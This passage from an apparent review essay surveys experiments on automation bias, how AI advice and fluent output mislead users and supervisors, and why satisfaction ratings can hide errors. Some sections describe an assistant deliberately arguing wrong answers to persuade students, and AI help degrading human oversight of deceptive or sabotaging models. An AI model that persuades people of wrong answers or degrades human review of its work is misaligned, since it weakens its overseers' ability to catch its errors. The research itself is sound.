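Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and exposure to AI explain the difference, though they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Timing and skill might also explain it. They surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and many people gained experience of AI in between. The cadets were also much better at the task, identifying 77 percent of aircraft correctly in practice rounds, while the public identified 52 percent, about what they would have got by guessing. People who can't do a task have good reason to take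 advice on it, and a statistical adjustment for practice scores may not remove the whole effect.

### Refusing good advice

People can also make results worse by rejecting an aid that is right. Kahn and colleagues give as one example the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

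Their own experiment appears to show that such refusals are common. They report that participants in both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, while the public followed wrong advice in 9 percent and cadets in 4 percent. (The 9 and 4 percent are lower than the 18 and 8 percent above because they are shares of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong.) Taken at face value, these figures would make under-reliance by far the larger problem.

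The 45 percent figure is probably too high. Kahn and colleagues say they analyzed only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but the number of trials does not fit that description. Each of the 702 members of the public saw five easier images, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so they should have received AI advice in about 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 trials. The analysis includes 1,592, so it seems to cover nearly all of them, including those in which correct advice confirmed a correct answer and there was nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues also caution that they cannot tell distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

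Other evidence for under-reliance is more modest but consistent. Rosbach and colleagues concluded that the experts in their study were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first judgement, whether or not the AI was right. They also cite a general finding that people given advice move only about 30 percent of the way towards the other person's estimate, when about 50 percent would usually be better. A reviewer who often overrules an AI tool is therefore not necessarily a good one, since someone who rejected every summary would catch every error but make the tool useless.

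### Learning that an aid is wrong

People might learn how much to rely on a tool by watching it perform. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 American adults and an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Participants watched ten attempts, of which one, three or five went wrong. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price, and participants paid it only if they had bid at least that much. This rule gave them a reason to bid exactly what they thought the chance was worth.

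The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone who did not mind risk and expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate would have valued the chance at 45, 35 and 25 cents. People therefore adjusted in the right direction but by too little, and they undervalued the most reliable version of the tool the most. The comparison is rough, because success also depended on how well participants wrote their own instructions. Bids did not differ significantly between errors on simple diagrams and errors on complex ones, although the researchers had expected errors on simple ones to put people off more.

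Participants in this experiment saw every error and then a count of them. Someone reading AI summaries of contracts gets no such count. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people aren't told whether an answer was right.

In the first two experiments, students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned to it. Depending on the group, the assistant was right in all of the first four conversations, in half of them or in none. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student's original answer.

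The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation with the assistant. In the fifth conversation, the assistant persuaded 95 percent of the students for whom it had always been right and 61 percent of those for whom it had always been wrong. The 128 students in the second experiment received no feedback, and the assistant persuaded 90 percent of the first group and 89 percent of the second. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference to how much students relied on the fifth answer.

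In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the student had felt unsure about, so changing the answer was easy. A third experiment, with 420 students, used the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95 percent. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer, and the researchers randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not. The table shows how many of the students who talked with the assistant gave up their correct answer.

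| | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| No feedback | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row is not statistically significant. In the top row, feedback protected students from the assistant that was always wrong, but it may have left them more exposed to the one that had been right. Two thirds of the students who had seen that assistant give four correct answers then gave up an answer they had been almost certain of because of its wrong advice. A good track record makes the next error harder to catch, even when people trust the tool because they have checked its earlier answers.

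The assistant's arguments also made students more likely to adopt a wrong answer. In the third experiment, some students saw only a one-line message stating which answer was correct. Across all conditions, 17 percent of them adopted the wrong answer, compared with 42 percent of those who had a conversation.

Even without feedback, students had some ability to tell when the assistant was wrong. In the first conversation of the second experiment, which was about a question they had felt confident on, the assistant persuaded 88 percent of those it disagreed with when it was right and 54 percent when it was wrong. Students also had some sense of its record. Asked to rate how often it had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave an average of 4.0 if it had always been wrong and 3.0 if it had always been right. Their behavior on the fifth question did not reflect this awareness.

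The setting was unrealistic in some ways. Real tools are seldom wrong five times in a row, and developers do not usually instruct them to mislead. The participants were psychology undergraduates who typically spent about a minute on each conversation and had nothing at stake. But the lack of feedback is realistic, since people may not discover an error in a contract summary for months.

### Judging AI outputs with AI help

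As AI systems produce longer and more complex work, one proposal is to have people supervise them with help from AI. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected the most data so far on whether this works for judgements that matter to safety. They assembled 3,957 questions with known answers from eight datasets. In some, people had to decide whether a plan of action was dangerous, an AI model was being deceptive or an AI agent was secretly sabotaging its task. Others tested factual knowledge, reasoning or judgements about bias. The researchers kept only datasets on which a screening AI model scored below 70 percent, so that there would be errors to catch.

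The study recruited 416 people through Prolific, an online research platform, to answer questions under three conditions. Some people worked alone. Others saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, an Anthropic model, in random order, each with a short reason but no indication of which the model preferred. In the third condition, Google's Gemini divided the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about, and people could edit those and answer the rest. At least three people answered each question in each condition, and the most common answer counted as the group's.

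Overall accuracy hardly changed. People answered 62.5 percent of questions correctly on their own, 61.7 percent with the three suggestions and 64.5 percent with the divided questions. But on questions that the models got wrong when working alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent with Sonnet's suggestions and from 36.2 to 21.8 percent with Gemini's help. On questions that the models got right, it rose by 7.3 and 11.5 points, respectively.

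The average conceals this because the gains and losses nearly cancel out. The table converts the published percentages into approximate numbers of questions.

| | Correct where the model was right | Correct where the model was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compared with Sonnet** | *of 2,584* | *of 1,373* | *of 3,957* |
| People alone | 1,969 (76%) | 504 (37%) | 2,473 (62.5%) |
| With three suggestions | 2,158 (84%) | 283 (21%) | 2,441 (61.7%) |
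| **Compared with Gemini** | *of 2,509* | *of 1,448* | *of 3,957* |
| People alone | 1,949 (78%) | 524 (36%) | 2,473 (62.5%) |
| With divided questions | 2,238 (89%) | 316 (22%) | 2,554 (64.5%) |

With Sonnet's suggestions, people gained about 189 correct answers where the model was right and lost about 221 where it was wrong, for a net loss of 32. With Gemini's, they gained about 289 and lost about 208, for a net gain of 81. In both cases, people lost answers on the questions that needed a human supervisor, and the model could have supplied the answers they gained on its own.

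The average would be even more misleading with a better model. Suppose people had the same success rates in each column, but Sonnet was right on 95 percent of questions instead of 65:

- People alone: 0.95 × 76.2 + 0.05 × 36.7 = 74.2 percent
- With three suggestions: 0.95 × 83.5 + 0.05 × 20.6 = 80.4 percent

An organisation's reviewers would be right on only 21 percent of the questions the model got wrong, down from 37 percent, but the organisation might conclude that they were doing better because it would see overall accuracy rise by six points.

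Shi and colleagues describe their results as observational comparisons, not causal effects of the help. They ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned people to conditions at random. Some groups were also small. In one dataset, people recognised 89.7 percent of the dangerous plans without help, compared with 81.2 and 84.9 percent with the two kinds of help. But only 11 people gave the unassisted answers, so a few careful individuals could account for the difference.

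The researchers classed each question by whether the model was right when it answered alone, not by whether the advice people saw was right. On two of the datasets, which contain 39 percent of the questions, the model could search the web when it worked alone but not when it was helping people. People may therefore have seen correct advice on some questions counted as model errors, and wrong advice on some counted as successes. The drop from about 36 to 21 percent fits the pattern of automation bias in the older experiments, but it does not directly measure how often people accepted wrong advice.

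Other results come closer to doing so. Sometimes the answer that Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another of its suggestions was right. In those cases, only 11 percent of the people who chose a suggestion picked the right one in a dataset on deception, and 16 percent in one on emotional intelligence. They couldn't see the ranking, so they weren't simply deferring to it. Perhaps Sonnet's reasons for the wrong answer were more convincing. Gemini was supposed to leave the uncertain parts of a question to people, but in the largest dataset it filled in 96 percent of the answers, which left people mostly reviewing its work.

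Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is right to treat groups of people differently, but Sonnet's suggestions lowered it by 26 points on a set of factual questions. An organisation therefore could not safely assume that help that works for one task will work for another.

People working alone were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 percent of all questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5 percent. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78 percent, well above either. Shi and colleagues tried to make that choice automatically, testing 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even with the best rule for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 points below always using whichever source was more accurate overall. They think changing what people see may be more promising.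 In an earlier fact-checking experiment that they cite, people relied on the AI more appropriately when it showed them search results and evidence but not its verdict.

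## How unnoticed errors can raise a rating

Users can mark a tool down only for the faults they know about. If one tool's errors are harder to spot than another's, it may get a higher rating even though its output is worse. A small model with invented numbers illustrates when this would happen, but it is not a finding about real tools.

### Two tools and their errors

Suppose a tool gets a share *e* of its outputs wrong, and its users notice a share *d* of those errors (their error-catch rate). Users then notice errors in *e* × *d* of all outputs and miss errors in *e* × (1 − *d*). Suppose also that ratings depend only on the errors users notice, so a tool's rating falls as *e* × *d* rises.

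Suppose the legal department tries two summarisers on 100 contracts each. Most of Tool A's errors are easy to spot, such as garbled company names. Tool B writes smoothly but sometimes gives a wrong date or leaves out a clause.

| Per 100 summaries | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong summaries | 10 | 20 |
| Share of errors that staff notice | 60% | 20% |
| Errors noticed | 6 | 4 |
| Errors missed | 4 | 16 |

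Suppose AI tool A makes 10 errors and tool B makes 20 on the same amount of work. Staff notice and correct six of A's errors but only four of B's. They have fewer complaints about B, so they rate it higher, even though it leaves 16 errors in the files and A leaves four.

In general, the tool with more errors (B) gets the higher rating when users notice fewer errors in its work:

*e*(B) × *d*(B) < *e*(A) × *d*(A)

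Dividing both sides by *e*(B) × *d*(A) gives the condition for a reversal:

*d*(B) / *d*(A) < *e*(A) / *e*(B)

In the example, the left side is 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.33 and the right side is 10 / 20 = 0.5, so the ratings put the tools in the wrong order. If staff noticed more than 30 percent of B's errors, A would get the higher rating.

The closer two tools are in accuracy, the more easily the less accurate one can get the higher rating. If B made 11 errors instead of 20, it would be rated higher than A even if staff noticed 54 percent of its errors and 60 percent of A's. If B made 50, staff would have to notice fewer than 12 percent of them for it to be rated higher. Ratings should therefore be more useful for telling very good tools from very bad ones than for choosing between two similar products.

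When users notice the same share of errors in both tools, the left side of the condition is 1 and the right side is less than 1, so no reversal can occur and ratings can track quality. This is roughly true of tasks such as booking a flight. It is less likely to be true of AI tools that differ in how polished their writing is or how easily users can check a source.

At the other extreme, a user who never checks the output may notice no errors. If *d* is zero, *e* × *d* is zero however bad the tool is. An employee who approves every summary unread sees no errors to complain about, so a high rating could reflect either an excellent tool or a complete lack of oversight.

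Better oversight can lower the rating. If staff started to notice 60 percent of tool B's errors, they would notice 12 instead of 4 and miss 8 instead of 16. The department's files would be more accurate, but a manager who looked only at the satisfaction score would conclude that the tool had got worse.

Judging hospitals by the complications they record creates a similar problem. Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias*, examined blood clots after about 955,000 major operations in the United States. Per 1,000 patients, the quarter of hospitals that scanned least often did 32 scans and recorded 5.0 clots, while the quarter that scanned most often did 167 scans and recorded 13.5 clots. Hospitals with more accreditations and other signs of quality gave preventive treatment slightly more often, yet recorded more clots. The clot rates allow for differences in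 patients' risk, but perhaps not fully, so more scanning may not explain the whole gap.

Evidence on AI users is weaker. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people put ten questions each to a chatbot and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Of the 1,976 answers that came with links to sources, participants checked only 193 (10 percent), where checking meant just hovering over a link to see its web address. They tended to trust the answers they checked less. This fits the model if checking revealed faults, but Ding and colleagues interpret it as a sign that people are more likely to check answers they already doubt.

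### Fluency, liking and effort

Ratings also depend on things other than errors, such as processing fluency, the ease with which people take in information. People often treat this ease as a sign that they have understood the information or that it is true.

In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) compared two ways of teaching 149 physics students at Harvard. Each student attended one class as a polished lecture and another in which small groups tried to solve the problems before the instructor explained them. For each topic, both versions used the same slides and handouts. Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on a test after the group work than after the lecture, but rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread; half of one would move an average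 student to about the 69th percentile.) In interviews, 15 of 17 students described the group classes as disjointed compared with the lectures.

Students who considered the instructor effective felt they had learned more, by about half a standard deviation. Deslauriers and colleagues treat this as an effect of fluency, because interviews showed that students took "effective" to mean clear, organised and smooth. But a student who simply enjoyed the class might have rated both the instructor and their own learning highly. An earlier experiment that they cite isolates fluency better. People watched a five-minute video of a lecturer who either spoke fluently or spoke unclearly and avoided eye contact. Both groups remembered the same amount, but those who saw the poor speaker expected to remember less.

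AI tools can write fluently even when they are wrong. In an experiment in *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), readers who had no other signals to judge by gave fluent false text an average score of 6.28 and true text 5.78, a difference that could be due to chance. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) cites research by Steyvers and colleagues in which people trusted longer answers more, even when those answers were less accurate. Polished writing could therefore raise tool B's rating both by pleasing readers and by making them less likely to notice errors.

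Links to sources may have a similar effect. Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with links more than answers without them, even when the researchers had taken the links at random from other participants' questions. Random links raised trust less than relevant ones did.

People may also give a tool they like credit for qualities they have not assessed. This is called the halo effect, in which a general impression of someone affects judgements of their separate qualities. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed 118 students one of two versions of an interview with a Belgian college instructor, who acted warmly in one and coldly in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating. Those who saw the warm version also rated his mannerisms and accent more favourably. Another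 34 students watched without sound and rated his appearance and mannerisms about the same in both versions, so the difference was not simply due to him smiling more in one of them.

Most of the students Nisbett and Wilson asked denied that how much they liked the instructor had affected their other ratings. Those who had seen him act coldly believed the reverse, that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less.

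The halo effect may be weaker for accuracy than for a person's accent, because a termination date is either right or wrong, while an accent is a matter of taste. But Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment by Landy and Sigall in which male students gave an essay higher marks when they believed that an attractive woman had written it. The difference was especially large when the essay was poor, even though the students had the whole text and could have judged it on its merits. If a pleasant interface has the same effect, the legal department can't solve the problem by adding a question about accuracy to its survey, because users who like the tool would rate its accuracy higher too.

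Checking also takes effort, and people may rate a tool lower because of it. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), 297 people wrote two professional briefs with an AI assistant. For the first brief, about half used an interface that prompted them to specify their goals and break the task into parts before the AI produced a draft. They spent an average of 28 minutes on the brief, compared with 16 for the others, and their briefs scored 0.29 standard deviations higher. An AI model scored all the briefs, and human raters who read a sample of 107 found a larger advantage.

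Yet the people who wrote the better briefs rated the AI about a third of a point less helpful on a five-point scale. They also felt less in control and reported a heavier mental load (4.7 against 4.0 on a ten-point scale). Their extra effort went into planning, so this is only indirect evidence about checking. Kewenig and colleagues cite a more relevant study, in which Ghosh and colleagues compared several ways of making people think before they accept an AI's plan. The method that reduced overreliance most was not the one participants found most helpful.

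Effort doesn't always lower ratings. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of 146 medical students, much like the Harvard one. Like the Harvard students, they learned more from group work, by 0.27 standard deviations, but they also felt they had learned more, by 0.56. They had worked in teams during their first year and spent only a minute or two discussing each question, so the group work may have been less of a struggle. Staff might likewise come to appreciate a summariser that makes checking quick, for instance by showing the relevant clause beside each statement.

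If checking does feel like a burden, careful users could rate even an error-free tool lower than careless users do, because they spend effort checking and find nothing wrong.

### Where the model is too simple

The model treats the share of errors that users notice as fixed, but users may discover more errors later. Suppose that after six months staff have found 8 of tool A's 10 errors and 12 of tool B's 20. B now has more known errors, and a new survey would correctly rank A above B. This happens only if staff find the errors and trace them to the tool. If someone misses a deadline because of a wrong date in a summary, a colleague may get the blame instead of the tool.

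*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that a single rating at the time of use may mislead when the consequences of an output come later. An experiment in *RLHS* (2025) supports this. Participants consulted an AI model before deciding whether to buy a product, rated the model immediately, and rated it again after learning more about the outcome. The experiment compared a model trained on immediate ratings with one trained on ratings that took simulated consequences into account. The first model received slightly higher immediate ratings, although its advice served people less well. Its immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with how much people benefited, whereas the second model's did.

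Users also hear about errors from one another. Suppose a summariser regularly omits penalty clauses that appear in an annex, and each of ten employees has a 20 percent chance of noticing. If they check independently, there is an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one of them notices. That person can warn the others, and all ten may then give the tool a lower rating. Reputation can therefore make ratings more accurate, but mainly for recurring faults, since a wrong date in a single contract may have only one reader. A good reputation can also lead users to miss errors, because Jones and colleagues found that a good record makes people more likely to accept the next wrong answer.

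Users can also perceive errors that aren't there, as Skitka's students did when they underestimated how often their aid was right. In the model, noticed errors can never exceed actual ones, so it cannot explain why a good tool would get a poor rating from users who wrongly reject its work. The model also counts every error equally, whereas users may forgive a dozen misspelt names but abandon a tool over one wrong termination date. If so, ratings would follow quality more closely than the model implies, provided that users notice the wrong date.

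Experts probably notice a larger share of errors than novices. In *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay on automation bias, Stein argues that people without expertise fall back on how polished an answer looks. Deslauriers and colleagues found modest statistical support for this among their physics students. The more a student already knew, the better their feeling of having learned matched their test score. The pathologists who gave up correct estimates on an AI's advice show that expertise is only a partial safeguard.

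Differences in expertise can distort comparisons even when the tool is the same. If senior lawyers notice six of tool A's ten errors and trainees notice only two, the trainees will have fewer complaints and rate the tool higher. They will also let eight errors through, compared with the lawyers' four.

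## Experiments that compare users' ratings with scored results

The model in the previous section shows how a worse tool could earn a better rating, but not whether real users behave that way. To find out, researchers have to collect people's ratings and score what they did. Most experiments that do both give people an AI's advice on questions with known answers.

### Explanations, and designs that make people think

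Much of the current concern about judging AI tools by users' opinions goes back to two papers by Zana Buçinca, a computer scientist at Harvard, and her co-authors. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a given share of each meal. A simulated AI recommended an answer and was wrong about one meal in four. Of the 102 participants, 18 worked alone, 19 saw only the recommendation and 65 also saw an explanation, which listed the ingredients the AI had recognised for half of the meals and showed four meals presented as similar for the other half.

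Sixty-three percent of participants preferred the AI that listed ingredients to the one that showed similar meals, 65 percent trusted it more and 68 percent found it more helpful. But when the AI's recommendation was wrong, participants answered 48 percent of questions correctly with the lists and 63 percent with the similar meals. When the recommendation was right, they answered 81 percent correctly with the lists and 78 percent with the similar meals, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers repeated the experiment and got the same main results.

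The AI made three right recommendations for every wrong one, so the difference almost disappears in overall accuracy, which works out to about 73 percent with the lists and 74 percent with the similar meals. A company that compared the two versions on ratings and overall accuracy would probably have chosen the lists.

The preference depended on what people were doing. In a companion experiment, 183 other people had to predict the AI's decision instead of making their own, and 62 percent preferred the similar meals. Eight of 11 people who made their own decisions while saying their thoughts aloud, a common technique in usability tests, also preferred the similar meals. The researchers suspect that talking made these people examine the explanations more closely. If so, people may prefer one version of a tool in a usability test and another in everyday work.

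*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* also contains evidence in favour of ratings. People who saw explanations of either kind trusted the AI more than people who saw only its recommendations (3.56 against 3.17 out of 5), and they answered more questions correctly (74 against 68 percent). A manager who followed the ratings would have been right about whether to include explanations, but wrong about which kind to use.

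A year later, in *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways of making people think before they accept advice. They asked 199 people to pick out the ingredient in a meal that had the most carbohydrate and choose a substitute with a similar flavour. The simulated AI was again right 75 percent of the time. Two of the designs showed its advice and explanation at once. Three others, called cognitive forcing designs, made people either decide for themselves, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the advice. Each participant worked with two designs and rated both.

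| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trust in the AI's suggestions (1–5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
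| "The system was complex" (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The statement about frequent use is almost word for word the first item of the SUS. People agreed with it least when they had no AI, although that was when they did best on the questions the AI got wrong. Preferring to have the AI was reasonable, since it helped them overall, but their ratings don't show how well they handled its errors.

According to the paper's summary, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The averages support this only weakly. Cognitive forcing designs scored slightly lower on trust and preference, but both differences could be due to chance. Only the difference in perceived complexity was clear. The correlations are stronger evidence. People who trusted the system more, or wanted to use it more, did worse on the questions the AI got wrong.

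That correlation may partly reflect differences between people. Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by how much they enjoy demanding mental work. Those who enjoy it less found the right ingredient 44 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the others, and gave somewhat higher ratings, though again the difference in ratings could be due to chance. If less careful people also rate more generously, higher ratings would accompany worse performance even if liking the system had no effect on anyone's work.

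The same division suggests that better checking does not always make a tool less popular. People who enjoy mental effort liked cognitive forcing less than immediate advice (3.44 against 3.75) and trusted it less (3.56 against 3.89). The others rated the two about equally, and they too found the right ingredient more often with cognitive forcing when the AI was wrong (26 against 9 percent), although they did not reliably choose better substitutes.

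### Comparing designs and comparing users

A difference between the average results of two designs is not a correlation across users, and the two can have opposite signs. Suppose three lawyers use a contract summariser that shows its summary at once, and three others use a version that makes them read a clause of the contract first. Each works through summaries that contain ten planted errors.

| | Ratings (1–5) | Errors caught | Average rating | Average caught |
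|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary shown at once | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Clause first | 2, 3, 4 | 4, 5, 6 | 3 | 5 |

Within each design, lawyers who give higher ratings catch more errors, with a correlation of 1. But the design with the lower average rating leads lawyers to catch more than twice as many errors. Pooling all six lawyers gives a correlation of −0.05, which would suggest that ratings and error-catching are unrelated.

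A manager choosing between the two designs should compare the averages, while one deciding which lawyers' work needs a second check should look at the correlation among users of the design the department already has. Most of the experiments in this field compare groups, so they are better evidence for choosing a design than for deciding whose work to check.

### The same work with its errors hidden or visible

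*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), a study by Microsoft and Harvard researchers, varied how much people could see of an AI's errors while keeping the errors the same. It used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person described a piece and an AI model had to pick it out of 24 similar ones and place it on a board that the person could not see. The AI often replied by repeating the person's description, which did not show whether it had picked the right piece.

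The researchers asked 210 new participants to read these exchanges as if they were the human player. After each move, participants said whether they would accept it, ask for a change, ask for an explanation or give clearer instructions. At the end, they rated how smooth the interaction was. The AI had chosen the right piece in only 36 percent of moves, so a careful participant should have challenged most of them.

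Each participant saw one of five versions. Two used the AI's original messages, one with a view of the board and one without. A third added a precise description of the chosen piece to the messages. The last two included that description and sometimes expressed doubt. In one of these, the researchers used the answer key to add doubt to about half of the wrong moves. In the other, the messages expressed doubt when the AI's own estimates showed that it was unsure which piece the person meant.

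| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Smoothness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 79% | 78% | 4.08 |
| Description added | 79% | 57% | 3.38 |
| Description, doubts placed with the answer key | 74% | 36% | 3.29 |
| Description, doubts placed by the AI's own estimates | 60% | 50% | 3.33 |
| Original messages and the board | 65% | 30% | 3.00 |

People who read only the original messages accepted wrong moves as readily as right ones and found the interaction smoothest. People who could see the board accepted the fewest wrong moves and gave the lowest rating. The AI's moves were the same in every version, so the rating fell by about a point only because people learned more about the moves, as the model of noticed errors predicts.

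The low rating from people who saw the board was also the most accurate, because the two players were misunderstanding each other. Good oversight helped people see that the collaboration was poor.

The ratings did not show whether the doubts were well placed. The two versions with doubts got almost the same smoothness score (3.29 and 3.33). But participants' acceptance rate was 37 percentage points higher for right moves than for wrong ones when the researchers placed the doubts, and only 10 points higher when the doubts were based on the AI's estimates. Those estimates were often wrong, so the doubts discouraged people from accepting good moves as well as bad ones.

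Across the five versions, the correlation between average smoothness and the share of wrong moves accepted works out at 0.94. This high correlation comes from only five group averages, so it is a poor guide to individual users, as is Sauro's correlation for grouped data. The participants were also judging other people's recorded exchanges, with nothing at stake, and might have paid closer attention to a game of their own.

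### Ratings of finished work

Most AI tools at work help people produce something, such as a plan or a report, and researchers need grades for that work before they can compare its quality with users' ratings. In *From Task Success to Productive Success*, Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026) studied 184 sessions in which people worked with AI agents to plan trips, analyse tables of data or summarise research. An AI model graded the finished work using a scoring guide for each task. On a sample of sessions, its grades correlated with human readers' grades at 0.68.

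Users' satisfaction had a correlation of 0.03 with the AI's grades for the quality of the work. With 184 sessions, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.12 and 0.17, which rules out a strong relationship with those grades. Errors in the grades would weaken the correlation somewhat, but they are unlikely to have hidden a strong relationship between satisfaction and quality. Even users' direct ratings of the outcome's quality had a correlation of only 0.14 with the grades.

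Imai and colleagues also had 42 people use OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to test a hypothesis about a large collection of chatbot conversations and present the result as a chart. The correlation between the quality of what people submitted and their confidence in it was 0.00. Quality's correlations with their ratings of effectiveness and speed were −0.05 and −0.02. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate relationship, since the true correlations could be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.3.

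The ratings differed more clearly in how they related to effort. Imai and colleagues estimated the effort in each session from the amount of text the user wrote, plus half of the amount the AI wrote and the user had to read. Among travel plans with the top grade, the most laborious session took about 70 times as much effort by this measure as the easiest. Among sessions with similar grades, longer ones had lower satisfaction ratings (a correlation of −0.24) but higher confidence ratings (0.41). Effectiveness ratings showed no clear relationship with length.

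Imai and colleagues suggest that people see a long exchange as a nuisance when they think about satisfaction, and as an investment when they think about confidence. The two figures come from different tasks and different people, so the tasks might explain part of the contrast. But the same 42 people rated both confidence and effectiveness, and only confidence clearly rose with effort. So if the legal department surveys users to find out whether its summariser saves work, the answer may depend on which of these questions it asks.

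The experiment on writing professional briefs, in which people given planning prompts wrote better briefs but found the AI less helpful, had a second stage. Everyone wrote another brief without the prompts. Those who had used the prompts before still wrote slightly better briefs, by 0.21 standard deviations, and no longer reported a significantly heavier mental load than the others. A company that surveyed staff only after the first brief would have recorded the prompts' drawbacks and missed this later benefit.

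People in that experiment also noticed only part of their own improvement. Those who had used the planning prompts wrote instructions for the second brief with smaller steps and clearer goals. They said that they broke the task into smaller steps, but did not report setting clearer goals. Kewenig and colleagues suggest that people can see a list of steps, whereas a clearer goal may just feel like knowing what they want.

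### Confidence when the AI is wrong

A manager could ask staff how confident they are in the work they do with a tool, which seems closer to a question about accuracy than asking whether they like it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how bad AI advice affects people's confidence. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film. Participants could always decline to answer.

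The researchers deliberately set the AI up to be wrong by asking about details that people rarely describe online and choosing a model that got them wrong almost every time. In most of the experiments, they showed participants wrong answers recorded from that model. Across the groups with no money at stake, people answered 27.5 percent of the questions correctly without the AI and 9.2 percent with it. People with the AI also rarely admitted that they didn't know an answer. In one experiment, they declined to answer 3 percent of questions, compared with 44 percent without the AI.

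Only one of the five experiments measured confidence. It had 812 participants, some of whom gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

| | Average confidence (0–100) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 30 | 28% |
| No AI, money at stake | 38 | 33% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 76 | 10% |
| AI available, money at stake | 74 | 17% |

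Without the AI, people's average confidence was close to the share of questions they got right, and both were higher when money was at stake. With the AI, their confidence was far higher than their accuracy. Having money at stake made them consult the AI less and answer more questions correctly, but their confidence hardly changed, so it didn't reflect the improvement.

Part of the rise in confidence could come from people without the AI declining to answer, since someone who writes "I don't know" presumably reports little confidence. But they declined only 17 percent of questions in this experiment. Even if they reported zero confidence every time they declined, their confidence on the questions they answered would have averaged only about 36, less than half the figure for people with the AI.

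These results do not show how often AI advice misleads people in practice. The researchers also tried GPT-5.5 and other more capable models, which frequently answered most of the questions correctly, although all failed on the hardest. If the advice had been right nearly every time, an average confidence of 76 would have been too low. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test mostly correct advice. They cite experiments in which Shaw and Nave varied the AI's accuracy. People who consulted an AI that made errors became less accurate but more confident.

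People can also overestimate their results when an AI does help. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which 246 and 452 people answered logic questions like those in the American law school admission test. In the first, people with an AI model scored about 3 points higher than a benchmark for people without one. They got about 13 of 20 questions right but estimated they had got about 17.

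People often overestimate their scores without AI too, so the AI may not have caused the four-point gap. The people with the lowest scores usually overestimate the most, but this pattern weakened or disappeared among those who used the AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* argues that AI lets novices produce work that looks like an expert's, so people can no longer judge their own ability by looking at their work. If so, self-assessment would be a poor way for a department to identify the staff who need help.

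*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) provides weak evidence that people's feelings of confidence followed their accuracy. People answered questions on art, cities, sarcasm and census data before and after seeing AI advice that was right 78 to 90 percent of the time. Accuracy and the confidence score both rose after the advice, and they rose most on the tasks with the most accurate advice. However, the researchers counted confidence in a right answer as positive and confidence in a wrong answer as negative, so the score tends to rise when people get more answers right, even if they feel no more certain.

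### Ratings by people who can't check the answer

People who ask an AI about a symptom often can't check the answer. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), lay people rated medical answers from doctors and from an AI, and researchers sorted the AI's answers into high and low accuracy groups.

| | Average trust | Average satisfaction |
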